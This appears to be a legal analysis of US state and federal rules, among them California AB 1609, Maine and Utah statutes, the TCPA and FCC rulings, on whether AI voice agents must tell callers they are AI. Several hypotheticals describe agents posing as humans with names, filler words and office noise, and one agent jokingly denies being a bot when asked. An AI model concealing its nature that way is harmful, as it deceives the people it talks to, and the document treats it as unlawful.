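The FTC can infer likely injury from materiality when it alleges deception, but fraud claims, most private suits and the unfairness test require a loss. A change in behavior isn't automatically a loss, since a truck driver who accepts a load from an undisclosed AI caller may earn good money from it.

Suppose a voice agent that uses filler words and a human name sells Ana a $300 extended warranty for her car. She would have hung up if she had known it was an AI. If the warranty is worth $300, she has lost the chance to make that choice but is arguably no poorer. If other companies sell the same warranty for $200, she has overpaid by $100. The seller can argue that a human salesperson would have charged her the same. Ana can reply that she would have kept all $300 if the caller had said it was an AI. Her reply is stronger under a law that requires only that she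 lost money because of the practice than under one that requires her to show how much worse off she is.

Ana also has to prove that she would have hung up if she had known the caller was an AI, and an experiment can't prove that about one person. If an undisclosed agent sells to ten people in a hundred and a disclosed one sells to two, about eight of the ten buyers bought because they didn't know, but nobody can tell which eight. An attorney general could rely on the average to show that the practice affects sales. A court hearing Ana's own claim would want evidence about her, such as a recording in which she asks for a person.

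An unfairness case would have to meet all three parts of that test. Losing twenty-eight cents' worth of time is a small harm even when it happens to many people, so a regulator would have a stronger case if it relied on unwanted purchases or misused information. The deployer would argue that people could have avoided the injury by asking whether the caller was human. That argument is weak if the agent sounded so human that people had no reason to ask, and even weaker if the agent lied to people who asked.

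The benefits a deployer would claim humanlike callers bring everyone, such as cheaper calls that are easier to follow, don't justify concealment if the company can keep most of them while disclosing. The truckers' experiment suggests it can. When a call combined humanlike cues with a disclosure, drivers responded about as often as they did to the plain script, and more of them were willing to take the load. UNC Kenan-Flagler presents this as a way for companies to be honest without losing performance.

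Debt collection might produce the most serious injuries. Fang and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans was greater when the situation called for a negative emotion, and they advise managers to "use negative-emotion AI strategically to boost compliance and efficiency". A borrower who thinks an angry person is on the line might pay a debt she doesn't owe, or skip her rent to pay one she does. Distress alone would not ordinarily satisfy the FTC's unfairness test, but a missed rent payment is a financial loss. Collectors' records show how much borrowers paid, but a regulator would also need to find out which other bills they skipped to pay it.

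## Which American state laws require a voice agent to identify itself?

To prove deception under general consumer-protection law, a regulator needs evidence of what a call conveyed and whether the truth would have mattered to the person who answered. A disclosure statute can remove the need for most of that evidence, because the regulator only has to show that the deployer was required to make a disclosure and didn't. Several states have passed such statutes since 2018, but none of the main ones requires every voice agent to identify itself on every call.

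The duty to disclose usually depends on one of four things:

- whether the deployer intended to mislead
- whether a reasonable person would think the voice was human
- whether the person on the line asks
- whether the deployer used AI for a particular purpose

Humanlike cues can help prove intent and persuade a reasonable person that a human is speaking. They make no legal difference if the duty to disclose depends on whether someone asks or whether AI is used.

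### Intent to mislead

Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state with intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. Under the core section, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the ban applies only if whoever uses the bot also knowingly sets out to deceive the other person about "the content of the communication" in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

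The double requirement is hard to meet. A company that disguises its voice agent as a person but describes its product accurately means to mislead the buyer about who is calling, but perhaps not about what the caller says. A prosecutor could argue that "this is Emily" is part of the content, and the statute doesn't settle whether it is.

The law probably doesn't cover ordinary phone calls either. It defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, according to Legalfina's *Section § 17940*. A phone call doesn't appear on either, but an agent that visitors speak to through a button on a company's website fits the definition better.

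Where the law does apply, humanlike cues are evidence of intent. Frontdesk advertises its background noise as a way to make callers sense a live person, and a deployer who bought it after reading that would struggle to give another reason for using it. A filler word that covers the pause during a database lookup is weaker evidence. A deployer who never noticed that its agent played office noise by default may not have intended to mislead anyone. Even the most incriminating cue helps prove only one of the two intentions, because a recording of ringing phones isn't evidence that anyone lied about the price.

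Private citizens can't sue under the bot law. Epiq, a legal-services company, puts the maximum fine at $2,500 per violation, under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

In 2025 California legislators tried to remove the intent requirement. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that it disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't try to mislead people about its identity. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could believe were human, and set a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

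Humanlike cues were among the reasons for the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 410* (2025), describes a voice model from the startup Sesame that imitates breaths and chuckles, and stumbles over its words. The staff quoted a journalist's remark that "These imperfections are intentional" and warned that people who mistook such a voice for a human on the phone might reveal information they would otherwise protect. They thought an opening disclosure would be relatively simple to program.

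AB 410 might have restricted humanlike cues even after an agent disclosed that it was a bot. Playing office noise after the disclosure, for example, could still have counted as attempting to mislead. But the bill kept the phrase "online account or application" in its definition of a bot, so whether it covered phone calls would have been open to dispute. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in August 2025, and it went no further.

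### What a reasonable person would believe

California's newer law, AB 1609, applies regardless of intent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses must not represent that a customer-service chatbot is human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into believing otherwise.

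The law covers voice agents, even though it uses the word "chatbot". Its definition includes any AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses in natural language for customer service, and other parts of the law explicitly cover service by telephone. The business must make the disclosure in the medium of the conversation, so a voice agent has to make it aloud, and a notice on the company's website would not be enough.

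The ban on representing a chatbot as human clearly covers "I'm a real person" and probably covers "this is Emily at the front desk". A prosecutor could argue that fillers and office noise also represent that a human is speaking, but the law doesn't define "represent", so the two sides would again argue about what an "um" conveys. The duty to disclose avoids that dispute because the prosecutor only has to show that the agent as a whole is likely to fool a reasonable person.

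The listening experiments would be useful evidence of that, since even people trying to catch machines often missed them. Turning off the cues wouldn't necessarily free a deployer from the duty, since a natural voice can fool people without them. A mechanical voice, like the one that late-paying borrowers in China easily recognized, might not trigger the duty.

Legislators made the test easier to meet as the bill progressed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the duty applied if a reasonable person "would be misled". The final wording is "is likely to be misled", which is closer to the FTC's test for deception.

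Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether each call is a separate violation. If it is, a company that made 1,000 calls without the required disclosure could owe nearly $10 million.

### Does AB 1609 cover sales calls?

The law may cover outbound sales calls, although "customer service" suggests calls that people make when something has gone wrong, and the debate over the bill was mostly about those. The definition of a customer-service chatbot includes service for "prospective and existing customers" relating to a sale, which an agent arguably provides when it phones people and answers their questions about a product. The law also does not limit the duty to disclose to conversations that the customer starts.

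The bill's history supports this reading. Legislators kept the phrase "prospective customers" although business groups asked them to remove it. The groups argued in the California Chamber of Commerce's opposition letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), that such people can end the conversation and go to a competitor.

A company could still rely on the definition of "customer", which covers a person residing in California and uses "the customer's account address" to determine residence. A stranger who receives a cold call has no account, so the company could argue that she isn't a customer. That reading would leave "prospective" with little meaning, though the word could still refer to account holders who are thinking of buying something else. The company could also argue that selling doesn't count as service.

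AB 1609 therefore probably covers a large company's calls to existing account holders, including sales calls. Whether it covers cold calls is less clear. Coverage of debt collection is even more doubtful, because chasing a late payment isn't obviously service relating to a sale or delivery, although the state's association of collectors did oppose the bill.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits a business from using a chatbot or "any other computer technology" to deal with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is dealing with a human, unless the business clearly notifies her that she isn't. The definition of a chatbot includes "aural" communications, meaning those that people hear. The law has no revenue threshold and doesn't mention accounts, so it plainly covers an outbound sales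 call. "May mislead" should also be easier to prove than "is likely to".

Violating Maine's disclosure law counts as a violation of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, its general consumer-protection law. Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* explains that the state can sue. A consumer who has lost money may also be able to sue.

Neither state's law specifies when in the call the disclosure must come. A deployer could try to delay it until the end, but that could still break the FTC's rule about first contact.

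### A question from the person on the line

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the other person asks. That person must make "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. The law covers audio, so it applies to voice agents. Asking "Are you a robot?" is clear enough, but saying that the agent sounds odd probably isn't.

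The duty to disclose when asked applies however human a voice agent sounds. But people have less reason to ask when the voice is convincing. The law therefore gives deployers an odd incentive to make their agents sound more human, since doing so can reduce how often they have to disclose.

Retell AI's "AI Disclosure When Asked" preset fits the Utah law almost exactly. If an agent denies being an AI, the deployer can't escape liability by arguing that the software made the statement. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine the deployer up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the deployer to give up money it received through the violation.

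In Utah, when a doctor or another licensed professional provides services through generative AI in a "high-risk" interaction, the agent must identify itself aloud at the start, even if nobody asks. High-risk interactions include those that collect health, financial or biometric data, and those that offer personal advice someone might rely on for a major decision. This rule is part of a 2025 revision that narrowed the state's 2024 disclosure law (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*).

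A deployer in Utah can also protect itself by disclosing voluntarily. The state will not take action under these rules if the agent clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. It is unclear how often a voice agent must repeat the disclosure to meet the "throughout" requirement, but the division can make rules about it.

### The use of AI for a particular purpose

California's AB 3030 applies when a clinic, doctor's office or other health facility uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. According to AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), a voice agent must give a disclaimer at the start and end of the call and explain how to reach a human. These requirements apply whether or not the agent says "um" or could be mistaken for a person. The law exempts communications that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, but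 nobody can review a live reply before the patient hears it. State licensing authorities and the medical boards enforce the law.

Under AB 3030, clinical information doesn't include scheduling or billing. Westfield Clinic therefore doesn't have to make a disclosure when its agent moves Ben's appointment, but it would if the agent gave him a test result. AB 1609 might require a disclosure about scheduling calls from a chain of clinics with more than $500 million in revenue. It wouldn't require one from a hospital, because it exempts hospitals' communications about health care, including scheduling.

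A newer California health law, AB 1979, prohibits health facilities from using AI to perform clinical functions that require a license, but it adds no duty to disclose. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and its text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). A voice agent that diagnosed Ben's chest pain could break this law even if it had introduced itself as an AI. AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from posing as a licensed medical professional, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*. Naming an agent "Nurse Emily" would therefore be risky, though "Emily" alone might not be.

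California's AB 2905 of 2024 appears not to cover voice agents. It amended the state's rules for machines that dial numbers and play recordings. The rules define these machines by their ability to send out "a prerecorded message", according to the California Senate's *AB 2905* (2024), and a voice agent composes its replies during the call. For calls the rules cover, a live human must speak first, ask whether the person agrees to hear the recording, and tell them if it uses an artificial voice, according to AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 2905* (2024).

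An earlier draft would have gone further by expanding the definition to include artificial voices. In *AB 2905*, the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance recommended a disclosure duty instead, because the wider definition might have affected lawful robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has proposed adding AI disclosures to the federal telephone rules, which use different definitions.

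Louisiana's 2026 law, Act 559, requires a clear disclosure at the beginning of a political campaign call made with AI, but only if the call uses the voice of a public figure. Under this law, a campaign could phone every voter in the state using a synthetic voice that isn't a public figure's without identifying it as AI. In April, the bill had covered any campaign robocall generated with AI, as WBRZ's *Bill requiring AI disclosure on campaign robocalls advances past committee* reported. Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 639* (2026) gives enforcement to the state's Board of Ethics, with fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law took effect on August 1.

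Another Louisiana bill, HB 686, would have gone much further by criminalizing AI phone calls made without the required disclosure, with a fine of up to $750 and up to six months in prison, according to LegiPlex's *Louisiana House Bill HB686* (2026). It stalled after legislators referred it to a committee in February 2026.

California's legislature also passed SB 1050 in 2026, which would require advertisements to disclose prominent AI-generated performers. The bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Unlike a similar New York law, it would cover audio-only advertisements, but it is unclear whether a two-way sales call counts as an "advertisement".

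### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to a general duty to disclose. Its 2024 AI act would have required businesses to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system unless this was obvious. The state replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new version, SB 26-189, concerns AI that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money or admit them to a college (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026; Wilson, *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*, 2026).

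A voice agent that screens loan applicants in Colorado might therefore require a notice because of the lending decision, regardless of how human it sounds. An agent selling car warranties makes no such decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Federal policy could also override state AI laws, as the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) suggests.

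Colorado also passed a law on conversational AI services, which takes effect on the same day. It covers systems open to the general public that "primarily" simulate human conversation, including aloud, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. Wilson reports that operators will have to remind children regularly that they are talking to a chatbot. The law fits an AI companion much better than an agent that phones selected customers to sell them something.

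The table compares the laws most relevant to a live call from a business or campaign.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Live phone calls | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Intent to mislead about identity and content | Probably not | Public authorities | $2,500 per violation |
| California AB 1609 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Yes, by large businesses | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 |
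| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Yes | The state, and perhaps consumers | Set by general consumer law |
| Utah | A clear question, or high-risk professional use | Yes | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation |
| California AB 3030 | AI communication about clinical information | Yes | Licensing authorities | Licensing sanctions |
| Louisiana Act 559 | AI use of a public figure's voice | Yes, in campaigns | Board of Ethics | $2,500, then $5,000 |

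### One sales call under each kind of law

Suppose a warranty company with $900 million in annual revenue uses a voice agent to call Ana about her car. The agent introduces itself as Emily, hesitates before stating prices it already has, and plays recorded office noise in the background. It describes the warranty accurately. Ana never asks whether Emily is human, and she pays $300.

If Ana lives in California, the bot law probably won't apply to the company. The call wasn't online, and the office noise shows an intent to mislead her about the caller but not about the warranty. From January 2027, a prosecutor would have a better case under AB 1609, because the name, the hesitations and the noise make it more likely that a reasonable person would be misled. That case would be strong if Ana already had an account with the company, but open to dispute if she had never dealt with it.

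In Maine, the company has almost certainly broken the law, whether or not Ana is already a customer. In Utah, it hasn't unless she asks whether Emily is human. If Ana says, "Sorry, am I talking to a real person?" and Emily laughs and replies, "Last time I checked!", the company has violated the Utah law, even though the reply sounds like a joke.

No enacted law triggered by the use of AI covers this call, because Emily isn't discussing Ana's health or imitating a politician. Louisiana's HB 686 would have made it a crime to make the call without a disclosure, whether or not Emily used humanlike cues.

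If the company removes the name, the hesitations and the noise, a California prosecutor loses the best evidence of intent. In Maine and under AB 1609, the company can then argue that a plain synthetic voice wouldn't mislead a reasonable person, although a realistic one might. In Utah, the company still owes Ana a truthful answer if she asks.

If the agent instead began with "I'm an AI assistant", the company could probably keep the fillers in all these states. It would still have to avoid claiming later that the agent was human, and AB 1609's ban on such claims has no exception for businesses that have already disclosed. A company that calls nationwide can't reliably tell from a phone number where someone lives, so disclosing on every call may be simpler than sorting calls by state.

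### What businesses objected to in AB 1609

AB 1609's other main provision, a right to reach a human, attracted far more opposition. Large businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or give the customer an appointment within one business day. The Chamber and 15 other groups argued that time limits would make workers rush, increase the risk of fraud during identity checks, and require expensive new call centers.

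The final law addresses some of these concerns. It treats businesses that follow commercially reasonable standards as having made a good-faith effort, and it doesn't require businesses without phone service to start offering it. But the good-faith standard applies only to the right to reach a human. It wouldn't protect a business that failed to disclose because it reasonably but wrongly thought its agent sounded artificial enough.

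InternetWorks, a trade group, argued that the bill would discourage useful AI because a business that offered a chatbot to a few users could then have to provide human support to everyone. That objection is weak against the law as passed, because it requires large businesses to offer human service whether or not they use a chatbot. The law also excludes services that offer a free option.

The groups had more success reducing the fines than limiting how many a business might face. An earlier version of the bill imposed a $10,000 fine for every violation. The Chamber asked for a $2,500 fine for a first violation and a chance to correct the problem, and argued against counting each call as a separate violation. Legislators cut the fine for a first violation to $5,000 but did not adopt the other two requests.

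The Chamber's letter contains little objection to disclosure itself. By May the groups were thanking legislators for fixing disclosure requirements they had considered unclear and burdensome. They didn't argue that disclosure would reduce sales, though it eliminated about four in five sales in the 2019 experiment with loan customers. Their argument about prospective customers is also weak when applied to disclosure, because someone who dislikes talking to an AI can hang up and try a competitor only if she knows she is talking to one.

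### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, so a compulsory disclosure can violate it. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo developed this objection to laws like California's in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They accept that making a bot identify itself seems harmless, since it doesn't censor the message. But enforcing the rule may expose anonymous speakers, who might have to reveal themselves to prove they aren't bots. Lamo and Calo also stress that people use bots to inform, entertain and criticize, as well as to cheat.

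The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised a similar objection to AB 410. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the group argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest. It added that humans write the code for even sophisticated chatbots, so restricting a chatbot may restrict a person's speech.

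The committee's staff answered that software has no free-speech rights, and that the more independently an AI composes its words, the less clearly those words express any person's ideas. They cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the connection between what a system does and a human's right to speak. This answer is weak for many voice agents because they deliver a company's message. The warranty company, for example, chose Emily's pitch and probably wrote her greeting.

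The staff had a better reply, which is that the duty is limited. A deployer that discloses can still have its agent say anything it could lawfully have said before, and courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements because they burden speech less than most other restrictions. The state's position is even stronger for sales calls, because the Supreme Court gives commercial speech less protection than political speech and lets states ban commercial speech that misleads. AB 1609's rule against representing a chatbot as human is mostly a ban of that kind, and it doesn't compel anyone to say anything. A warranty company trying to sell to Ana also has a much weaker claim to anonymity than the critics and satirists who concern Lamo and Calo.

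How well a law withstands the objection depends partly on what triggers the duty to disclose. AB 1609 and the Maine law require businesses to disclose only where a reasonable person might mistake the AI for a human, and the disclosure corrects that mistake. A duty triggered by any use of AI is harder to justify, because it applies even to a mechanical voice that fools nobody. AB 3030 has a separate justification, since patients have reason to care whether a clinician has checked what they hear. A law that requires intent to deceive is the easiest to defend, and free-speech concerns may help explain why California's bot law requires it. The same Assembly committee raised such concerns in 2018.

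Disclosure rules for campaign calls are the hardest for a state to defend, because political speech receives the strongest legal protection. Louisiana's law covers only calls that use a public figure's voice, which excludes most AI campaign calls but makes the law easier to defend. A voter who hears an imitation of the governor asking for her vote may be badly misled about whose opinion she is hearing. Mistaking an unfamiliar synthetic voice for a volunteer is less serious, and a state that required disclosure in those calls would have to explain why correcting the mistake justified the burden on the campaign's speech.

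## What do the federal telephone rules require?

A company whose voice agent phones people in the United States must follow federal telephone law as well as state law. The main federal statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules under it. The rules generally require the company to get consent before its agent calls a cellphone or a home and to state who is responsible for the call. They don't require the agent to disclose that it is an AI, although people often assume they do.

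### Consent, identification and damages

The TCPA, as published on govinfo, requires callers to get a person's "prior express consent" before phoning them with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the call is for an emergency or the FCC has exempted it.

The kind of consent a call needs depends on its purpose. Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo explain in *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls* that a sales call needs written consent, while an informational call needs only ordinary consent. People often give ordinary consent without noticing, because the FCC has long treated giving a business a phone number as permission for calls related to the reason for giving it. Ana probably consented to calls about her car loan when she put her number on the application, and Ben probably consented to calls about his appointments when he registered at the clinic.

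The warranty company needs Ana's written agreement to receive sales calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice before it can call her with a sales pitch. An existing relationship with her isn't enough, because the FCC ended that exception in 2012, according to a summary by the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

The agent must also name the business responsible for the call at the start, and must give a callback number. A sales call must include an automated way to opt out of further calls. The identity rule covers only the business, so it does not require the agent to disclose that its voice is artificial. Vapi's "Alex from TechSolutions" greeting names the company but does not say that Alex is software.

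Anyone who receives an artificial-voice call without the required consent can sue under the TCPA for their actual loss or $500 per call, whichever is greater. A court can raise that to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. If the warranty company phoned 10,000 people without consent, it could owe between $5 million and $15 million. Ana could recover more than the $300 she paid for her warranty, and she wouldn't have to prove that Emily fooled her or that she would have hung up on an AI.

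### What the FCC decided in February 2024

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice. On February 8 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the TCPA. Its reason, as quoted by JD Supra, was that "a person is not speaking them".

On that reasoning, the TCPA's consent requirement applies no matter how human the voice sounds, and a company can't avoid it by adding or removing breaths and fillers. According to LexBlog, the FCC refused to exempt technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent".

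A company that has the required consent can use an AI voice in robocalls, so the FCC overstated its decision in the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

Contrary to another common claim, the ruling doesn't require callers to disclose that they are using AI. A template from plainstamp could give the impression that it does, because it cites the ruling and then supplies a script containing the sentence "The voice in this call is artificially generated." That disclosure is sensible, but the ruling leaves it optional. Six months later, the FCC wrote in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that its rules require callers to disclose their identity but not the technology behind an artificial voice.

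Ana's consent form would give a company a poor defense to a charge that the call itself misled her. The form disclosed that she might get calls with artificial voices at some point, but not that Emily was an artificial voice.

Humanlike cues can also make the TCPA harder to enforce, because fewer people will know that they can sue as the imitation improves. A person dialing by hand doesn't need this kind of consent, so if Ana thinks Emily is a person, she has no reason to suspect a violation.

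### Do courts have to agree with the FCC?

Many federal trial courts used to treat the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about unwanted faxes, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they aren't. A trial court must interpret the statute for itself, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect. A deployer that Ana sues can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong about AI.

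A deployer would probably lose the argument that its AI voice isn't artificial, since a voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Its best argument is that a two-way conversation falls outside the clause on home phone lines, which covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message". But the ban on calls to cellphones doesn't contain those words, and neither does the corresponding FCC rule, *Delivery restrictions*, in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations.

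The requirement of written consent for sales calls is more vulnerable. The statute requires only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the rule that it be in writing. If a court rejected that rule, the warranty company could rely on something Ana said to a salesman as consent. The FCC's exemptions are safer because Congress expressly gave the agency the power to grant them.

### The Telemarketing Sales Rule

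The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a telemarketer who phones a consumer to disclose promptly and truthfully who the seller is, that the purpose of the call is to sell something, and what is for sale. "This is Emily from your warranty company, calling to offer you extended cover for your car" would satisfy this requirement. Like the FCC's rule, it requires the caller to name the company but not to say whether the speaker is human.

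The rule is stricter about recorded sales messages. Under amendments the FTC made in 2008, published on govinfo, the seller needs the consumer's signed written agreement and must offer a way to opt out at the start of the message, by pressing a key or speaking. Whether this covers voice agents is uncertain. The FTC's rule refers to prerecorded messages, and a voice agent composes its sentences during the call. (The office noise behind it may well be a recording, but it would be a stretch to call that a message.)

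The part of the rule most relevant to deception bans false or misleading statements that induce people to pay for goods or services. If Ana asks whether Emily is human and Emily falsely says yes, a sale that follows may violate the rule. A knowing violation of an FTC rule, unlike ordinary deception, can bring civil penalties for a first offense. The provision fits an "um" less well, because an "um" is hardly a statement. The FTC invoked the rule in its 2025 case against the vendor Air AI, but over the company's own sales claims, not the sound of its agents.

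### Calls outside the rules

The largest gap in these rules is calls that people make to businesses. The FCC explains that the TCPA covers calls a business "made" or "initiated", not the technology it uses to answer the phone. The Telemarketing Sales Rule also mostly covers outbound calls, with exceptions for some inbound ones. Both therefore largely exclude an AI receptionist that plays typing sounds to everyone who phones an office.

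The consent rule doesn't normally apply to business landlines either. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes the rule as covering cellphones and nonbusiness landlines. When Duplex phoned a hair salon in 2018, it might have misled the employees who answered. If the salon used a landline, its staff would have had no right under the TCPA to refuse such calls in advance.

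Some calls to individuals are exempt too. The FCC lets businesses make certain automated calls to cellphones without consent, such as those about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments, if the calls meet its conditions. Noncommercial callers can use artificial voices in calls to home landlines without consent, up to three times in 30 days.

| Call by a voice agent | Consent under the TCPA | Opening disclosures under the Telemarketing Sales Rule |
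|---|---|---|
| Warranty company calls Ana's cellphone to sell | In writing | Yes |
| Westfield Clinic calls Ben's cellphone to reschedule | Ordinary consent, unless an exemption applies | No |
| Campaign calls a voter's home landline | None, for up to three calls in 30 days | No |
| Booking agent calls a restaurant's landline | None | No |
| Ana phones a company and an agent answers | None | Usually no |

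Neither set of rules requires the agent to disclose that it is an AI on any of these calls.

### The soundboard dispute

Before voice agents could hold a conversation, telemarketers used soundboards, which let a human operator listen to the customer and reply by pressing buttons that played short recorded clips. An operator who had a strong accent or read scripts poorly could therefore sell in the voice of a fluent native speaker.

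In 2009 the FTC's staff told one company that the restrictions on recorded messages didn't apply to soundboard calls, because the operator was responding to the customer in real time. The staff reversed this view in November 2016. By then they had complaints from people who got irrelevant answers or none, and evidence that some operators were handling several calls at once. They also concluded that the rule's wording covered soundboard calls even when an operator handled only one at a time, because every clip was a recording.

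An industry group, the Soundboard Association, sued, arguing that the FTC should have consulted the public before changing its position and that the change violated free speech. A trial judge ruled for the FTC, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit ordered the case dismissed because a staff letter was not a final agency decision that a court could review. The appeals court therefore didn't decide whether the staff had read the rule correctly.

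A parallel dispute arose at the FCC when the soundboard company Yodel asked it to rule that the TCPA didn't restrict its calls. The National Consumer Law Center's *Yodel Petition Comments* opposed the request, citing a Senate report from when Congress passed the act. According to the report, it was acceptable for a live caller to play an audio clip if the caller first got the other person's express consent. The FCC ruled against the soundboard industry in 2020 and, as LexBlog notes, drew on that decision in its 2024 ruling on AI.

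Deployers of voice agents have a weaker case that their calls are live than the soundboard companies did, because those companies could say that a human was listening and choosing every reply. If that doesn't make a call live, a call in which software does both is unlikely to count as live. The FTC staff's reasoning is less useful against AI, however, because it depended on the clips being recordings.

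Neither agency had to consider whether customers were wrong to think a person was on the line. Soundboard customers who thought so were right, although the voice belonged to someone else, whereas the same belief about a voice agent is false. The soundboard cases were about consent, but a regulator trying to prove deception by an AI can point to this false belief, which is simpler than any falsehood the soundboards created.

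### The disclosure the FCC proposed

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to disclose it clearly at the beginning of each call. Many people thought the agency already required this. Consent forms would also have to mention AI. The FCC asked whether a special tone or an icon on the phone's screen should accompany the disclosure, and whether companies could keep relying on consent they had already obtained. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls would be exempt from the TCPA's consent and identification requirements.

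The proposal would apply only to outbound calls, so businesses still wouldn't have to tell callers that a receptionist was AI. The disclosure requirement would depend on whether a call used AI, not how convincing the voice sounded, and the proposal wouldn't restrict fillers or office noise later in the call.

AARP, which represents older Americans, and Consumer Reports supported the plan, while political consultants opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. AARP argued that disclosure would alert people to possible fraud, but this is the weaker reason for the rule, because a criminal who clones a grandson's voice won't disclose it. The rule would mainly change the behavior of legitimate businesses.

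Some consumer advocates wanted a narrower rule. In *Reply Comments of National Consumer Law Center*, Saunders and Carter (2024) wrote on behalf of four consumer and privacy groups that many AI calls need no disclosure, such as a simple message that gives the time of a medical appointment. A human has decided what the message says, and it makes no difference to the patient whether a person recorded the words or software generated them.

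They supported disclosure, and specific consent to AI, for two types of call. The first uses a cloned voice, or an AI voice falsely presented as that of a particular business or government body. The second is interactive, with the AI asking and answering questions. Saunders and Carter argue that people on interactive calls may not realize they are talking to a machine, which matters because language models generate false information. They describe a debtor who thinks a human is calling while an AI works out how much she can pay and presses her for the money.

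By this standard, Westfield Clinic could leave Ben a one-way message in an AI voice without a disclosure, but would need one if the agent could discuss whether Monday suited him better. The standard is practical because a deployer always knows whether its agent can converse, but has to guess whether a reasonable person would take the voice for human. It would require some unnecessary disclosures from agents with obviously mechanical voices, but those would be a small burden.

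Deployers may cite the groups' position to show that an undisclosed AI voice isn't inherently deceptive. That is fair for a recorded reminder, but the position doesn't support calls from an agent that chats, hesitates and calls itself Emily, which are the kind the groups most wanted the FCC to regulate.

The comment period ended in the fall of 2024, and the FCC's leadership changed in January 2025. The agency appears not to have adopted the disclosure rule since.

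### Congress and the White House

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace varying state AI laws with a national policy. In it, he told the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard might cover only what developers publish about their systems, and not how a voice agent greets people on the phone. A broader standard could override disclosure laws like those in Maine and California, but the FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it power over AI models as well as communications networks.

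Members of Congress have proposed more direct rules. The Do Not Disturb Act, which Representative Frank Pallone introduced in 2024, would have required callers to disclose when they used AI "to emulate human interaction over text or phone", according to Scott and colleagues. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, is mainly about keeping jobs in the country. It would also require businesses to tell customers when they are using AI for customer service, and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. It could cover many of the inbound calls that the TCPA doesn't. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and appears to have advanced no further. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

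### Political calls without consent

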